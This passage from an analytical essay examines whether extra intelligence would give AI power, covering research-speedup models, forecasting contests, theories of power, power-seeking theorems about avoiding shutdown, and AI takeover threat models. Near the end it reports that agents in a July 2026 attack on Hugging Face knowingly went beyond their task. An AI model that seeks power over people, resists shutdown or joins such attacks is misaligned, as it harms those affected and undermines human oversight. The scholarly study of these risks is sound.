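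Joseph Henrich set out in 2004 how a population could become more skilled without anyone becoming cleverer. In his model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member, for example the best maker of fishing nets. Most learners fall short, but a few happen to do better than their teacher, and the next generation copies the best of them. The change in average skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

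Here N is the number of learners, α is how much skill a typical learner loses in copying, β is how widely their attempts vary, and ln is the natural logarithm. If α is 7 and β is 1, a group of about 600 just maintains its skills. A group of 6,000 gains 2.3 units of skill per generation and a group of 60 loses 2.3, though the people in all three groups are equally able.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia around the end of the last ice age. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians no longer made bone tools or ate fish. Henrich thought the population had become too small and isolated to keep up its more difficult skills. Some archaeologists answer that Tasmanians gave up fishing because they could get more food for the same effort in other ways. Comparisons of other societies also give mixed results. Pacific islands with more people had more kinds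 of fishing tools, but among hunter-gatherers the harshness of the environment often predicts the complexity of tools better than population size does.

Barak and Edelman argue that individual intelligence has not been a bottleneck for humanity since language developed. Henrich's equation suggests that this goes too far. Cleverer learners lose less when they copy, which makes α smaller. With β at 1, reducing α by 1 helps as much as multiplying the population by 2.7. Population size and individual ability can therefore each make up for a lack of the other.

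For copies of one AI, α would be close to zero because a computer can duplicate a skill perfectly, but β would also be small because the copies' attempts would be so similar.

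## How quickly extra intelligence stops paying

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) introduces the marginal returns to intelligence with the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which would gain little by hiring more pilots. Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker on the same land, and Amodei wants people to ask how much extra intelligence would add when other resources stay the same. If these returns become small soon after the human level, a superintelligence's extra ability would achieve little.

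Amodei doubts that his country of geniuses would transform the world within days, but he also rejects the view that it would add very little. He lists five things that could hold it back. Processes in the outside world take time, and cells need days to grow however clever the biologist is. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict. People set limits through laws, habits and clinical trial rules. Some things are physically impossible, such as travelling faster than light.

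The human limits apply only to an AI that respects them. Amodei assumes his AI does, because his essay is about what could go well. An AI trying to take power might break the law or experiment on people without their consent, so it would face fewer obstacles than the one he describes.

Most of the limits also weaken with time. An AI that lacked data could help design a better particle accelerator, or find a laboratory test to replace experiments on live animals. Amodei thinks intelligence will increasingly find ways around its bottlenecks, though never around the laws of physics.

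Amodei's main evidence comes from biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Some discoveries also came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The repeated successes are weak evidence, because a scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money and staff for the next. The CRISPR delay is better evidence, although biologists needed experiments to learn how the bacterial system worked.

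### Jones's model of research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones turns Amodei's question into a formula. He treats research as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analysing the results. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress. How much AI helps depends on three quantities.

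The first, γ, is the share of tasks that AI does. The second, C, is its cost advantage at those tasks. If $100 buys five solved problems from a mathematician and 500 from an AI, then C is 100. A laboratory has no reason to use AI for a task where AI's cost advantage is below 1.

The third quantity, θ, describes how strong the bottlenecks are. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, and a laboratory becomes a million times better at one of them. If θ is 1, the project's output is the ordinary average of the two and rises about 500,000-fold. If θ is −1, output is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smaller number, so output only doubles. In the limit as θ falls towards minus infinity, output depends only on the worse task and doesn't rise at all.

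Jones's equation for the rate of progress is, in slightly simplified form,

progress = kD / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here D is the budget, μ/M is what it costs a machine to do one unit of work, w/H is what it costs a person, and k covers everything else, including how hard the field has become. With no machines at all, γ is 0 and progress is kD divided by w/H. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the speed-up from AI. Since C is the human cost divided by the machine cost, this comes to

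speed-up = 1 / [γC^(−b) + 1 − γ]^(1/b)

An earlier study that Jones co-wrote estimated θ for hundreds of fields of science and technology. It was below 0 in all of them and about −1 in the typical field. The study measured how the contributions of human teammates combine, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. If θ is −1, then b is 1/2 and the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / (γC^(−1/2) + 1 − γ)²

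If AI has unlimited ability, the term containing C vanishes and research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². Research is then 4 times as fast if AI has that ability at half the tasks (γ = 0.5), and 100 times as fast if it has it at 90 per cent of them. With the strictest bottlenecks (b = 1), research is only 2 and 10 times as fast in these two cases.

| Share of tasks AI does | C = 4 | C = 100 | Unlimited C | Unlimited C, strictest bottlenecks |
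|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 28 | 100 | 10 |
| 100% | 4 | 100 | No limit | No limit |

An AI that does 90 per cent of the tasks and is 4 times as cost-effective as people speeds up research by exactly as much as one that does half of them and is 100 times as cost-effective. The range of tasks an AI can do matters more here than how cost-effective it is at them. Breadth also affects C, because C is an average that weak performance drags down. An AI that is 10,000 times as cost-effective as people at half of its tasks, and equal to them at the other half, has a C of about 4.

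These figures compare AI with research that uses no machines, but real laboratories already spend about a third of their money on equipment, materials and buildings. Taking this into account, Jones calculates that infinitely productive machines would make progress 2.25 times as fast if people kept all their present tasks. If AI could improve only half of the machines' work, because research would still need physical instruments such as microscopes, progress would be 1.44 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over slightly more than half of what human researchers do now, however intelligent it was. If it took over 80 per cent, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as today to reach the same speed-up.

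The hundredfold speed-up in the table also depends on reallocating money. When AI does 90 per cent of the work almost for free, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other 10 per cent and get ten times as much of that work done. The other factor of ten comes from the harmonic mean. Jones assumes that wages stay the same, which is reasonable for one laboratory but not if every laboratory tries to hire the same people at once. Extra spending also cannot always shorten the work, as with the drug in the earlier example, which needs six months of tests however fast its designers think.

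Jones takes the list of tasks as given. A very capable AI might find a method that skips the slowest task, which would make his figures too low. But new tools also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that people still do a large share of the important tasks in particle physics, even though computers have transformed parts of the field.

Extra intelligence will speed up some fields much more than others. Pure mathematics is nearly all thinking, so AI could speed it up enormously, whereas much of drug development consists of experiments. The economy as a whole also has bottlenecks, because people who can get software for almost nothing still need houses and hospitals. Jones points out that much smaller gains would still matter. If productivity grew by 2.6 per cent a year instead of 1.8, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's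 instead of about 15 times.

### Intelligence and excavators

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part, which changes the world, and an intelligence part, which decides how. A skilled excavator driver wastes fewer movements, but even a perfect one can't dig faster than the machine allows. They count surgery and classroom teaching as physical, even though both require thought, because someone has to be in the room.

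In their model, output Y depends on physical production P and intelligence I:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight τ measures the importance of the physical part, and ρ describes how easily one part can replace the other. Suppose τ is 1/2, ρ is −1, and P and I both start at 1, so that output is also 1. Doubling intelligence raises output to 1.33, and multiplying it by ten raises output to 1.82. No amount of intelligence can raise output above 2. If ρ is 1/2 instead, output has no ceiling, and a hundredfold increase in intelligence raises it to about 30.

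Much of the disagreement between cautious economists and excited AI researchers therefore comes down to whether ρ is negative. Kording and Marinescu think it is, but they take their value for ρ from estimates of how easily factories can replace workers with machines, which may not be a good guide to how easily intelligence can replace physical work.

Their other evidence has similar problems. They cite findings that each researcher contributes less to progress than in the past, but that could be because the easy discoveries are gone. A cleverer researcher might still do far better on the hard ones. They also cite surveys in which early chatbots saved users only about 3 to 5 per cent of their time, but today's AI agents can do much more.

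The ceiling in their model also rises when P rises, but so far P has grown slowly. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. The price of having AI do a given task has been halving about every six months. At that rate, it would take 14 months to fall by the same proportion. If AI learned to run factories that built more robots and more factories, physical production might grow much faster. The model explains why AI would need those factories but doesn't estimate how soon it could have them.

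### How many experiments a better mind would need

Yudkowsky and Soares responded to such limits by arguing that a better thinker needs fewer experiments. Suppose exactly one of a thousand compounds cures a disease in mice, and each test takes six months. A chemist who tests one compound after another will need about 500 tests on average, or 250 years. A cleverer chemist prepares ten mixtures and puts each compound into a different combination of them. Ten mixtures allow 1,024 combinations, enough for all thousand compounds. She tests the mixtures at the same time, and after six months she can identify the compound from which mixtures cured the mice.

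Even an unlimited mind would need at least ten yes-or-no results unless it already knew something about the compounds. If it could rule out 990 of them from existing data, four results would be enough, but it would still have to wait six months. Real compounds interfere with one another in mixtures, so the cleverer chemist's advantage would be smaller in practice.

Nobody knows how much an AI could learn from data that people already have. The basic laws of ordinary matter fit on a postcard, and in principle a large enough mind could deduce a great deal from them. But the same laws apply to dogs and rocks, so someone has to look at a dog to find out which proteins it has. The CRISPR case suggests that scientists overlook important things in data they already have, though we can't tell from one case how common this is.

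### How far ahead anyone can see

Chaos sets a different kind of limit. In a chaotic system, such as three stars pulling on one another, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a large error in predicting the future. Suppose the error in tracking a storm doubles every day. Measuring the storm a thousand times as precisely then adds about ten days of useful forecasts, and a million times as precisely adds about 20. Better reasoning can't recover information that nobody measured. Barak and Edelman use the same idea to question an AI chief executive's long-term strategies.

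An AI can sometimes control a system it can't predict. Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will lean in ten seconds, but can keep it upright by watching it and correcting each wobble. This requires constant observation and the ability to act, so in a chaotic system, an AI that already has access has an advantage over one that only has a clever plan.

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think human forecasters are already close to the best possible accuracy, because these events depend so much on chance.

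AI has since caught up with very good human forecasters. Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, runs tournaments between AI systems and a team of ten professionals. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the ratio of the probability the AI team gave the true outcome to the probability the professionals gave it, and the score is 100 times the logarithm of that ratio. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasters scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The 2025 score means that the AI team typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18 per cent lower than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the gap was about 0.3 per cent, far too small to distinguish from chance. The four best individual forecasters were still human.

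AI has done slightly better elsewhere. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) explains that he had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people, but changed his mind in August, when AI held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans and AI. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters. The next month, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal cup for the first time.

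In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. One system scored higher than the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often concern unusual events and so depend less on looking up past data. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to this two-year gap in *Not So Fast*. The company has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Another of its posts, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, adds that most of the questions with known answers so far looked only a short way ahead. The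 Metaculus tournament avoids the two-year gap because both teams forecast the same questions in the same season.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore survived so far, but only just. Their ceiling implies that AI should stay roughly level with the best people, so if AI pulls clearly ahead over the next few seasons, they were wrong about how much skill is left to gain. A tie doesn't show that both sides are near the ceiling. Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a forecaster's raw success rate reveals little because some questions are much easier than others, so the only practical test is to compare forecasters with one another. The tournaments also include questions on car deliveries and petrol prices, which don't test geopolitical judgement.

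Planning requires conditional forecasts, which these contests mostly leave out. A government considering sanctions, for example, needs to know what will happen if it imposes them and what will happen if it doesn't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among those on which AI's ability is still unclear. They are hard to score because only one of the two futures happens. Alexander also notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Even if AI never becomes more accurate than superforecasters, someone who can ask it ten thousand questions in an afternoon has an advantage over someone who can only afford to ask a human team ten.

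### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

These limits all lie outside the mind. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, suggested in March 2026 that intelligence itself also has an upper bound. He thinks of intelligence as how efficiently a mind turns information into skill, and efficiency can't exceed 100 per cent. On this view, raising intelligence is like "making the ball rounder", and eventually the ball is so round that further polishing hardly matters. Chollet accepts that clever people are not quite at the bound. He also accepts that machines have faster processing and better memory, but he thinks people can get most of those benefits from computers and other tools.

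Noah Smith had raised a similar possibility a year earlier. He remarked that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao's views on where to have lunch would sound like those of any fairly smart person. There may not be a way to choose a restaurant that is much better than the one a fairly smart person already uses.

Smith replies that AI could be transformative even if Chollet is right, because it combines humanlike thinking with a computer's other abilities, such as copying. He also gives the example of the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody at Zeiss knows the whole process, which relies on a great number of small tricks known to different employees. An AI connected to sensors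 throughout a competitor's factory might discover such tricks much faster than people do, by trying many small changes and keeping those that worked.

He also suspects that some parts of nature follow patterns too complicated for a person to grasp or explain, but still usable. Language seems to be one of them. Linguists never found a short set of rules that produced natural conversation, but AI models learned to converse from huge amounts of text. If economies or plasmas have patterns like these, a group of scientists working together couldn't match an AI, because each would have to put what they knew into words for the others. Language is by far the best example so far, and nobody knows how many others there are.

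Mathematics is the hardest case for the view that people are already near the ceiling. An AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with the company's AI, Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the problem that Yudkowsky and Soares's fictional Sable could solve (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Generations of excellent mathematicians had failed to prove it, even with the help of computers in the last few decades. Chollet could answer that the AI won through speed and memory rather than greater intelligence in his sense. That may be true, but an opponent with the same intelligence and a much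 better memory is still formidable, so his ceiling would be less reassuring.

The economy has changed far less. Smith finds that productivity has grown fairly well but not amazingly, employment is largely undisturbed, and the United States has slightly more long-distance lorry drivers than a decade ago. Jones's model would predict both results, since mathematics consists almost entirely of thinking, while haulage also requires physical work. But slow adoption would look much the same for now, because a company that bought its first AI agents this spring may not have reorganised its work around them yet. If adoption is the main obstacle, the economic effects should grow even if AI stops improving. If physical bottlenecks are the main obstacle, the effects will grow only as fast as people and machines can remove those bottlenecks.

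### When a small lead is enough

Models of research and production measure absolute advantage (how much more gets done), but power over others depends on relative advantage (how much better one side does than its opponents). Either can grow a lot while the other barely changes. A trading firm that learns to react to news a thousandth of a second before its rivals may take most of the profit, even though the world gains almost nothing. An AI that designs a cheap vaccine everyone can make would benefit the world a great deal but hardly change the balance of power.

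A speed-up that looks modest in Jones's model could therefore be decisive in a contest. If only one country's weapons laboratories got the 2.25-fold increase described above, they would do nine years' work in four, leaving their rivals five years behind. If every country got the same increase, none would gain a lead.

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an online essay, argues that AI could defeat humanity without extraordinary powers, just by repeatedly making slightly better decisions. Its example is a team video game in which each extra 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds of winning. The best players have about 14,000 points and average ones about 2,000, a difference of eight steps, so the odds are 3^8, or 6,561 to 1, in the best player's favor. But the gap between an ordinary player and the best in the world is large, and both start the game with the same resources.

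A simple gambling game shows what a very small advantage can do. An AI and its opponents share 100 coins. In each round the loser gives the winner one coin, and the game continues until one side has them all.

| AI's chance of winning each round | AI starts with 1 coin | AI starts with 10 coins | AI starts with 50 coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 51% | 4% | 34% | 88% |
| 55% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

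The table shows the AI's chances of ending up with all the coins. If it starts with half of them, an advantage of one percentage point per round makes it a strong favourite. If it starts with a single coin, it will probably lose even with a 55 per cent chance of winning each round, because a few unlucky rounds at the start would leave it with nothing. Starting resources and skill both matter, and a small advantage is most dangerous when someone has already given the AI a large share of the coins.

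Extra intelligence doesn't always give an AI an advantage. In noughts and crosses, a competent player can force a draw even against a superintelligence. To have an advantage in financial markets, an AI has to know something that the price doesn't already reflect. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by a little-known group called Vaticinus Research, examined two years of AI forecasts. It found that leading models' forecasts added almost nothing to the market price, and that newer models added no more than older ones. Superforecasters added much more, although that comparison rests on a single round of human forecasts. If the finding holds up, an AI can be as accurate as the best human forecasters and still have no advantage over people who look up the price.

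Opponents can also copy the AI's methods, rent the same model or work together against it, none of which the coin game allows. A gambler can quit after a few losses, but a company losing customers to an automated rival or a country under attack can't.

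## What an account of power without intelligence would need

In the coin game, the number of coins a player starts with can matter more than a small advantage in skill. But the coins have no defined real-life equivalent. They could stand for money, soldiers, votes or the passwords to a data centre. Anyone who thinks an AI's power would come from such things, and not from its intelligence, needs an account of power that lets us identify the powerful before we know who will win. If we call Stalin powerful because he got his way, and then say he got his way because he was powerful, our explanation is circular, which is Patel's mistake with a different word.

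A satisfactory account would answer six questions:

- Who holds the power, and over whom?
- Which actions or outcomes does it cover?
- What means does the holder use, and what do they cost?
- How do people gain power and lose it?
- Can power exist without anyone intending its effects?
- How could someone measure it in advance?

### Commands, agendas and wishes

In his 1957 article *The Concept of Power*, Robert Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who makes them turn off a road they meant to stay on does have power.

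Dahl measured power as a difference between two probabilities. Suppose a warehouse worker stays late 80 per cent of the time when his manager tells him to, and 20 per cent of the time when she doesn't. Her power over his staying late is 60 percentage points. Its scope is limited, since she can't tell him how to vote. Its base is his need for the job, and its means is the instruction. In 1962, the economist John Harsanyi added the cost of using power. A manager who has to pay double for the extra hours has less power than one who only has to ask.

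This definition doesn't mention intelligence, and the policeman need not have much of it. But Dahl recognised that powers of different scope are hard to compare. Sixty points over one man's overtime is obviously less power than five points over whether a country goes to war, but the numbers alone don't show this.

Steven Lukes objected in his 1974 book *Power: A Radical View* that Dahl looked mainly at who wins open disputes. Lukes called winning such disputes the first dimension of power. The second is keeping a matter off the agenda, so that nobody decides it. The third is shaping what people want, so that they have no complaint to raise.

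One of Lukes's examples comes from the political scientist Matthew Crenson, who compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls on air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that U.S. Steel hardly had to do anything, because its reputation was enough to keep the issue off the agenda for years. Someone who looked only at the company's commands would have found almost no sign of its power.

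The third dimension of power is the hardest to measure, because someone has to work out what people would have wanted without it. Lukes suggested watching how they behave when the power over them weakens. He also thought people could exercise power without realising it, but only if they could have acted differently. If they had no choice, he attributed the result to the structure of society, not to anyone's power.

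### When AI's gain is humanity's loss

Unlike power to do things, power over people requires someone to be subject to it. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses this distinction to examine the argument that AI systems will gain power and humanity will therefore lose it. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains power to do things through the money she earns, and her patients gain it through better health. The usual case for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns power to do things, so the argument uses "power" in two different senses.

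Bales then distinguishes three ways people could lose power. *Domination* means that AI has illegitimate power over them. A good basketball coach has power over the players but doesn't dominate them, because they accept that power and benefit from it. *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build decent lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity no longer influences the direction of civilisation. One of these can happen without another. If people kept most of the Earth's resources while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy, people could live well and still be disenfranchised.

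An AI's gains could harm humanity if both needed the same land or energy, or if the AI used its new abilities to control people. The risk depends largely on the scope of the AI's goals. A system trying to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, could always use more resources, while one that has a minute to advise on a share purchase needs few.

An AI would also need a reason to want power over people in particular. The two reasons Bales considers are that it might want their labour and that it might fear they would switch it off. Both apply only to an AI strong enough to control people but not so strong that their work and resistance no longer matter to it. Bales calls this range the "Goldilocks zone" and doesn't assume that it exists. An AI that only wanted people's resources could harm them without being in this range.

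Even in the Goldilocks zone, force may not be the best method. Countries often get what they want from one another through trade because war is expensive even for the winner. Harsanyi's question about cost is therefore important, because an AI that could hire people cheaply would have little reason to enslave them. Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly plausible under Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions, but that the arguments for those assumptions remain speculative.

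### Measuring a position

Computer scientists have tried to put a number on power to do things. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define a quantity they write in capitals, POWER, as the average value an agent could obtain from its present state over many possible goals. A state is a complete description of the agent's situation, and a goal assigns each state a reward. The formula is

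POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the total reward from the best possible plan starting in state s, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. R(s) is the reward for the present state, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over goals, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

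Suppose every state's reward is a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either gets the higher of two draws. The chance that both draws fall below x is x², so the higher one averages 2/3. With n such states to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1).

A state counts fully toward an agent's POWER only if the agent can stay in it. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay in one state but can visit a second only every other step. If the agent is very patient, its POWER is 7/12, less than the 2/3 it would have if it could stay in either state.

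Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a different measure, empowerment, in 2005. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes their description of it as "how much control or influence" an agent has. Empowerment treats the world as a communication channel and measures how much information an agent could send from its actions now to what it senses later. If an agent can bring about any of four distinguishable outcomes at will, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Eight outcomes would give 3 bits. Unreliable control counts for less. A switch that always turns a light on or off as intended provides 1 bit, but one that does the opposite a tenth of the time provides 0.53 bits.

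Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the concept of empowerment with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open, because it gives them another option. The formula for empowerment can also describe money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, or the sugar around a bacterium. This generality is attractive because it allows comparisons between very different kinds of agent without testing their intelligence.

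Both measures seem to describe a position regardless of who occupies it. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does roughly the reverse, since it holds the agent fixed and averages over environments. But POWER still assumes intelligence. It uses V\*, the value of the *best possible* plan, and so assumes a perfect planner in every position. Empowerment likewise uses the *maximum* information that any way of choosing actions could send. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) states the underlying assumption that the agent can choose its actions without constraint.

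The definition of POWER assumes that the agent follows a perfect plan. By that definition, everyone who buys a lottery ticket is in an excellent position, because they could choose the winning numbers. Turner and colleagues accept that this is odd, and offer a version that replaces the perfect plan with the best one the agent knows.

In their example, an agent can go left, where it will easily find two final states, or right, where there are three. Two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of 10 to the power of 10 billion. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a perfect planner has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that will never find those two states has 2/3 on the left and only 1/2 on the right. Which position gives an agent more power therefore depends on its ability to find the final states.

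At the same starting point, the same agent's POWER increases with its knowledge, from 1/2 if it acts at random to 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of the five final states and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five.

### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment also counts useless options. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person with four possible goals and three turns in which to reach one. A robot can give the person either of two controls. One is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. The person can flip one switch or none on each turn, and these eight choices give 9 bits of empowerment over three turns. The other control lets the person reach any of the four goals but gives only about 3.7 bits. A robot maximising the person's empowerment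 would therefore choose the useless switches.

Their second example is like a lift in which every button leads to the wrong floor. If each button reliably leads to a different floor, the lift transmits as much information as one with correct labels. A passenger who knew the wiring could go anywhere, but one who trusted the labels would never reach the right floor. Again, a measure of the position leaves out what the passenger knows.

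Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer to start from the goals a person could achieve. They build on a measure in which power is

log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … )

Each C is the person's chance of achieving one of the goals if they tried, and ζ, usually above 1, penalises unreliability. Someone certain to achieve any of four goals has a power of 2 bits. If ζ is 2 and the chance for each goal is a half, the sum is 4 × 1/4 = 1 and the power is 0 bits, the same as for someone who is certain to achieve one goal but can't achieve any others.

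The person's chance of achieving each goal depends on a model of how they actually behave, however foolishly, so competence is an explicit part of the calculation instead of a hidden assumption. But someone has to choose the list of goals and predict the person's behaviour, and doing either badly will give a bad measurement.

None of these formulas specifies whom the power is over; they treat other people as part of the environment, like the weather. Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER will disempower others. Calculating everyone's POWER before and after an event would partly solve this. Suppose two farmers can each choose between two crops, so each has a POWER of 2/3. If one buys the only well and can then choose among three crops, while the other can grow only one, their POWERs become 3/4 and 1/2. If instead one invents a better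 plough and both can then grow three crops, both POWERs rise to 3/4. The comparison would separate the cases Bales distinguishes, though it would not show whether the farmer who bought the well did anything illegitimate.

### What the power-seeking theorems leave out

Turner and colleagues used POWER to prove that, in many environments, most goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid being shut down. They did this by shuffling rewards among states. Suppose an AI can either shut down or stay on and choose between two rooms, and the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown is best in two of the six possible orders, and one of the rooms is best in the other four, so staying on is optimal for "most" goals.

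In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that such theorems show much about real AI. He points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The theorems show only that having options is useful for many goals, while a case for existential risk needs to show that AI systems would want power strongly enough to disempower humanity permanently.

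He also shares Müller and Cannon's complaint about an AI that can outwit humanity but can't question its own goals, which he calls the "wise fool" problem. The theorems also rest on almost no assumptions about the people who design the AI. If designers choose goals carefully, we can infer little about an AI's goals from the share of all possible goals that favour staying on.

His later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops this last point with the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the road. Thorstad values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber. With blackmail and murder added to the list, most arrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but it doesn't follow that he came close to being one.

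The paper also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the AI does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and there are still two rooms, the best outcome lies in Dreamland for 100 out of every 102 arrangements. The theorem then implies that most AIs would choose to enter Dreamland. Either this solves the shutdown problem, or a clever AI would realise that all these states are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour with or without Dreamland.

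The second answer is surely right, and it weakens the case for POWER as a measure as well as the argument about motives. By the formula, an agent confined to Dreamland has a POWER of 100/101, or about 0.99, although all it can do is count sheep. Like the board of useless switches, Dreamland scores well because the modeller has divided something unimportant into many pieces. The number of options is therefore a poor measure of power unless someone first decides which differences between the options matter.

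Thorstad's confidence in AI's moral understanding is less convincing. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. But a model's answer in a chat is weak evidence of how agents act. In July 2026, many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. The attack came nowhere near disempowering humanity, so it doesn't establish the strong claim he disputes, but it does show that an AI can recognise a limit and still violate it.

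Turner and colleagues say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, and they note that designers usually try to specify good goals. They also show that seeking POWER isn't always the best way to achieve a goal. In one small environment, heading for the state with more POWER is optimal for only a third of goals.

### A formula without a form

In October 2026, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki offered a broader scheme in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They write a system's effective power as

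P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here c is cognitive ability, a is autonomy, r is access to resources, d is delegated authority, k is coordination with other systems and people, and η is the surroundings, including institutions and safeguards.

The Sienickis usefully treat autonomy as a property of the whole deployment, because the same model can answer one question at a time or run continuously with tools. They also separate authority from access. A system may be able to open files that nobody has authorised it to read, or may influence the person making a decision it has no right to make itself.

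However, the Sienickis don't specify F, and nearly the whole disagreement about AI's power is about F. As in Kording and Marinescu's model of the economy, much depends on how far extra cognition can make up for a lack of other things. Yudkowsky and Patel could both accept the Sienickis' formula and still disagree as before, so it can't help anyone choose between competing views. The Sienickis acknowledge that the formula is a way of organising the factors and not a calibrated measure.

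It also describes power at a single moment, whereas the individual view is about how an AI would gain resources and authority. Suppose a company has 100 units of resources and grows by 2 per cent a year, while an AI starts with 1 unit. If the AI's cognition lets it grow by 10 per cent a year, it overtakes the company after 61 years. At 50 per cent a year, it takes 12. An AI that starts with nothing stays at nothing, whatever its growth rate. In this example, cognition contributes nothing directly to power but eventually determines who has more of it. An account that lists cognition as one ingredient beside resources and authority could miss this.

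### Four cases

The six questions are easiest to judge on very different examples, so the table gives short answers for a brilliant engineer stranded alone on an island, a head of state, a video site's recommendation algorithm, and a market of many small competing bakeries.

| | Stranded engineer | Head of state | Recommendation algorithm | Bakery market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | The engineer | Whoever is in office | Whoever can change its target | Nobody, unless the bakeries act together |
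| Over whom | Nobody | Citizens, officials, soldiers | Viewers and video makers | Every bakery and its staff |
| Over what | Food, shelter, tools | Laws, taxes, troops | What people see next | Prices and wages |
| Means | Hands and knowledge | Orders that others accept | The order of the list | The threat of losing customers |
| Cost | Time and effort | Favours and lost support | Computing, and viewers who get annoyed | The bakeries bear it, not a holder |
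| How it ends | Illness or injury | Election, coup or mass refusal | A new target, or viewers leave | Agreement, regulation or monopoly |
| A possible measure | What she can build in a year | How often officials obey orders they dislike | What people watch with and without it | How many bakeries could raise wages and survive |

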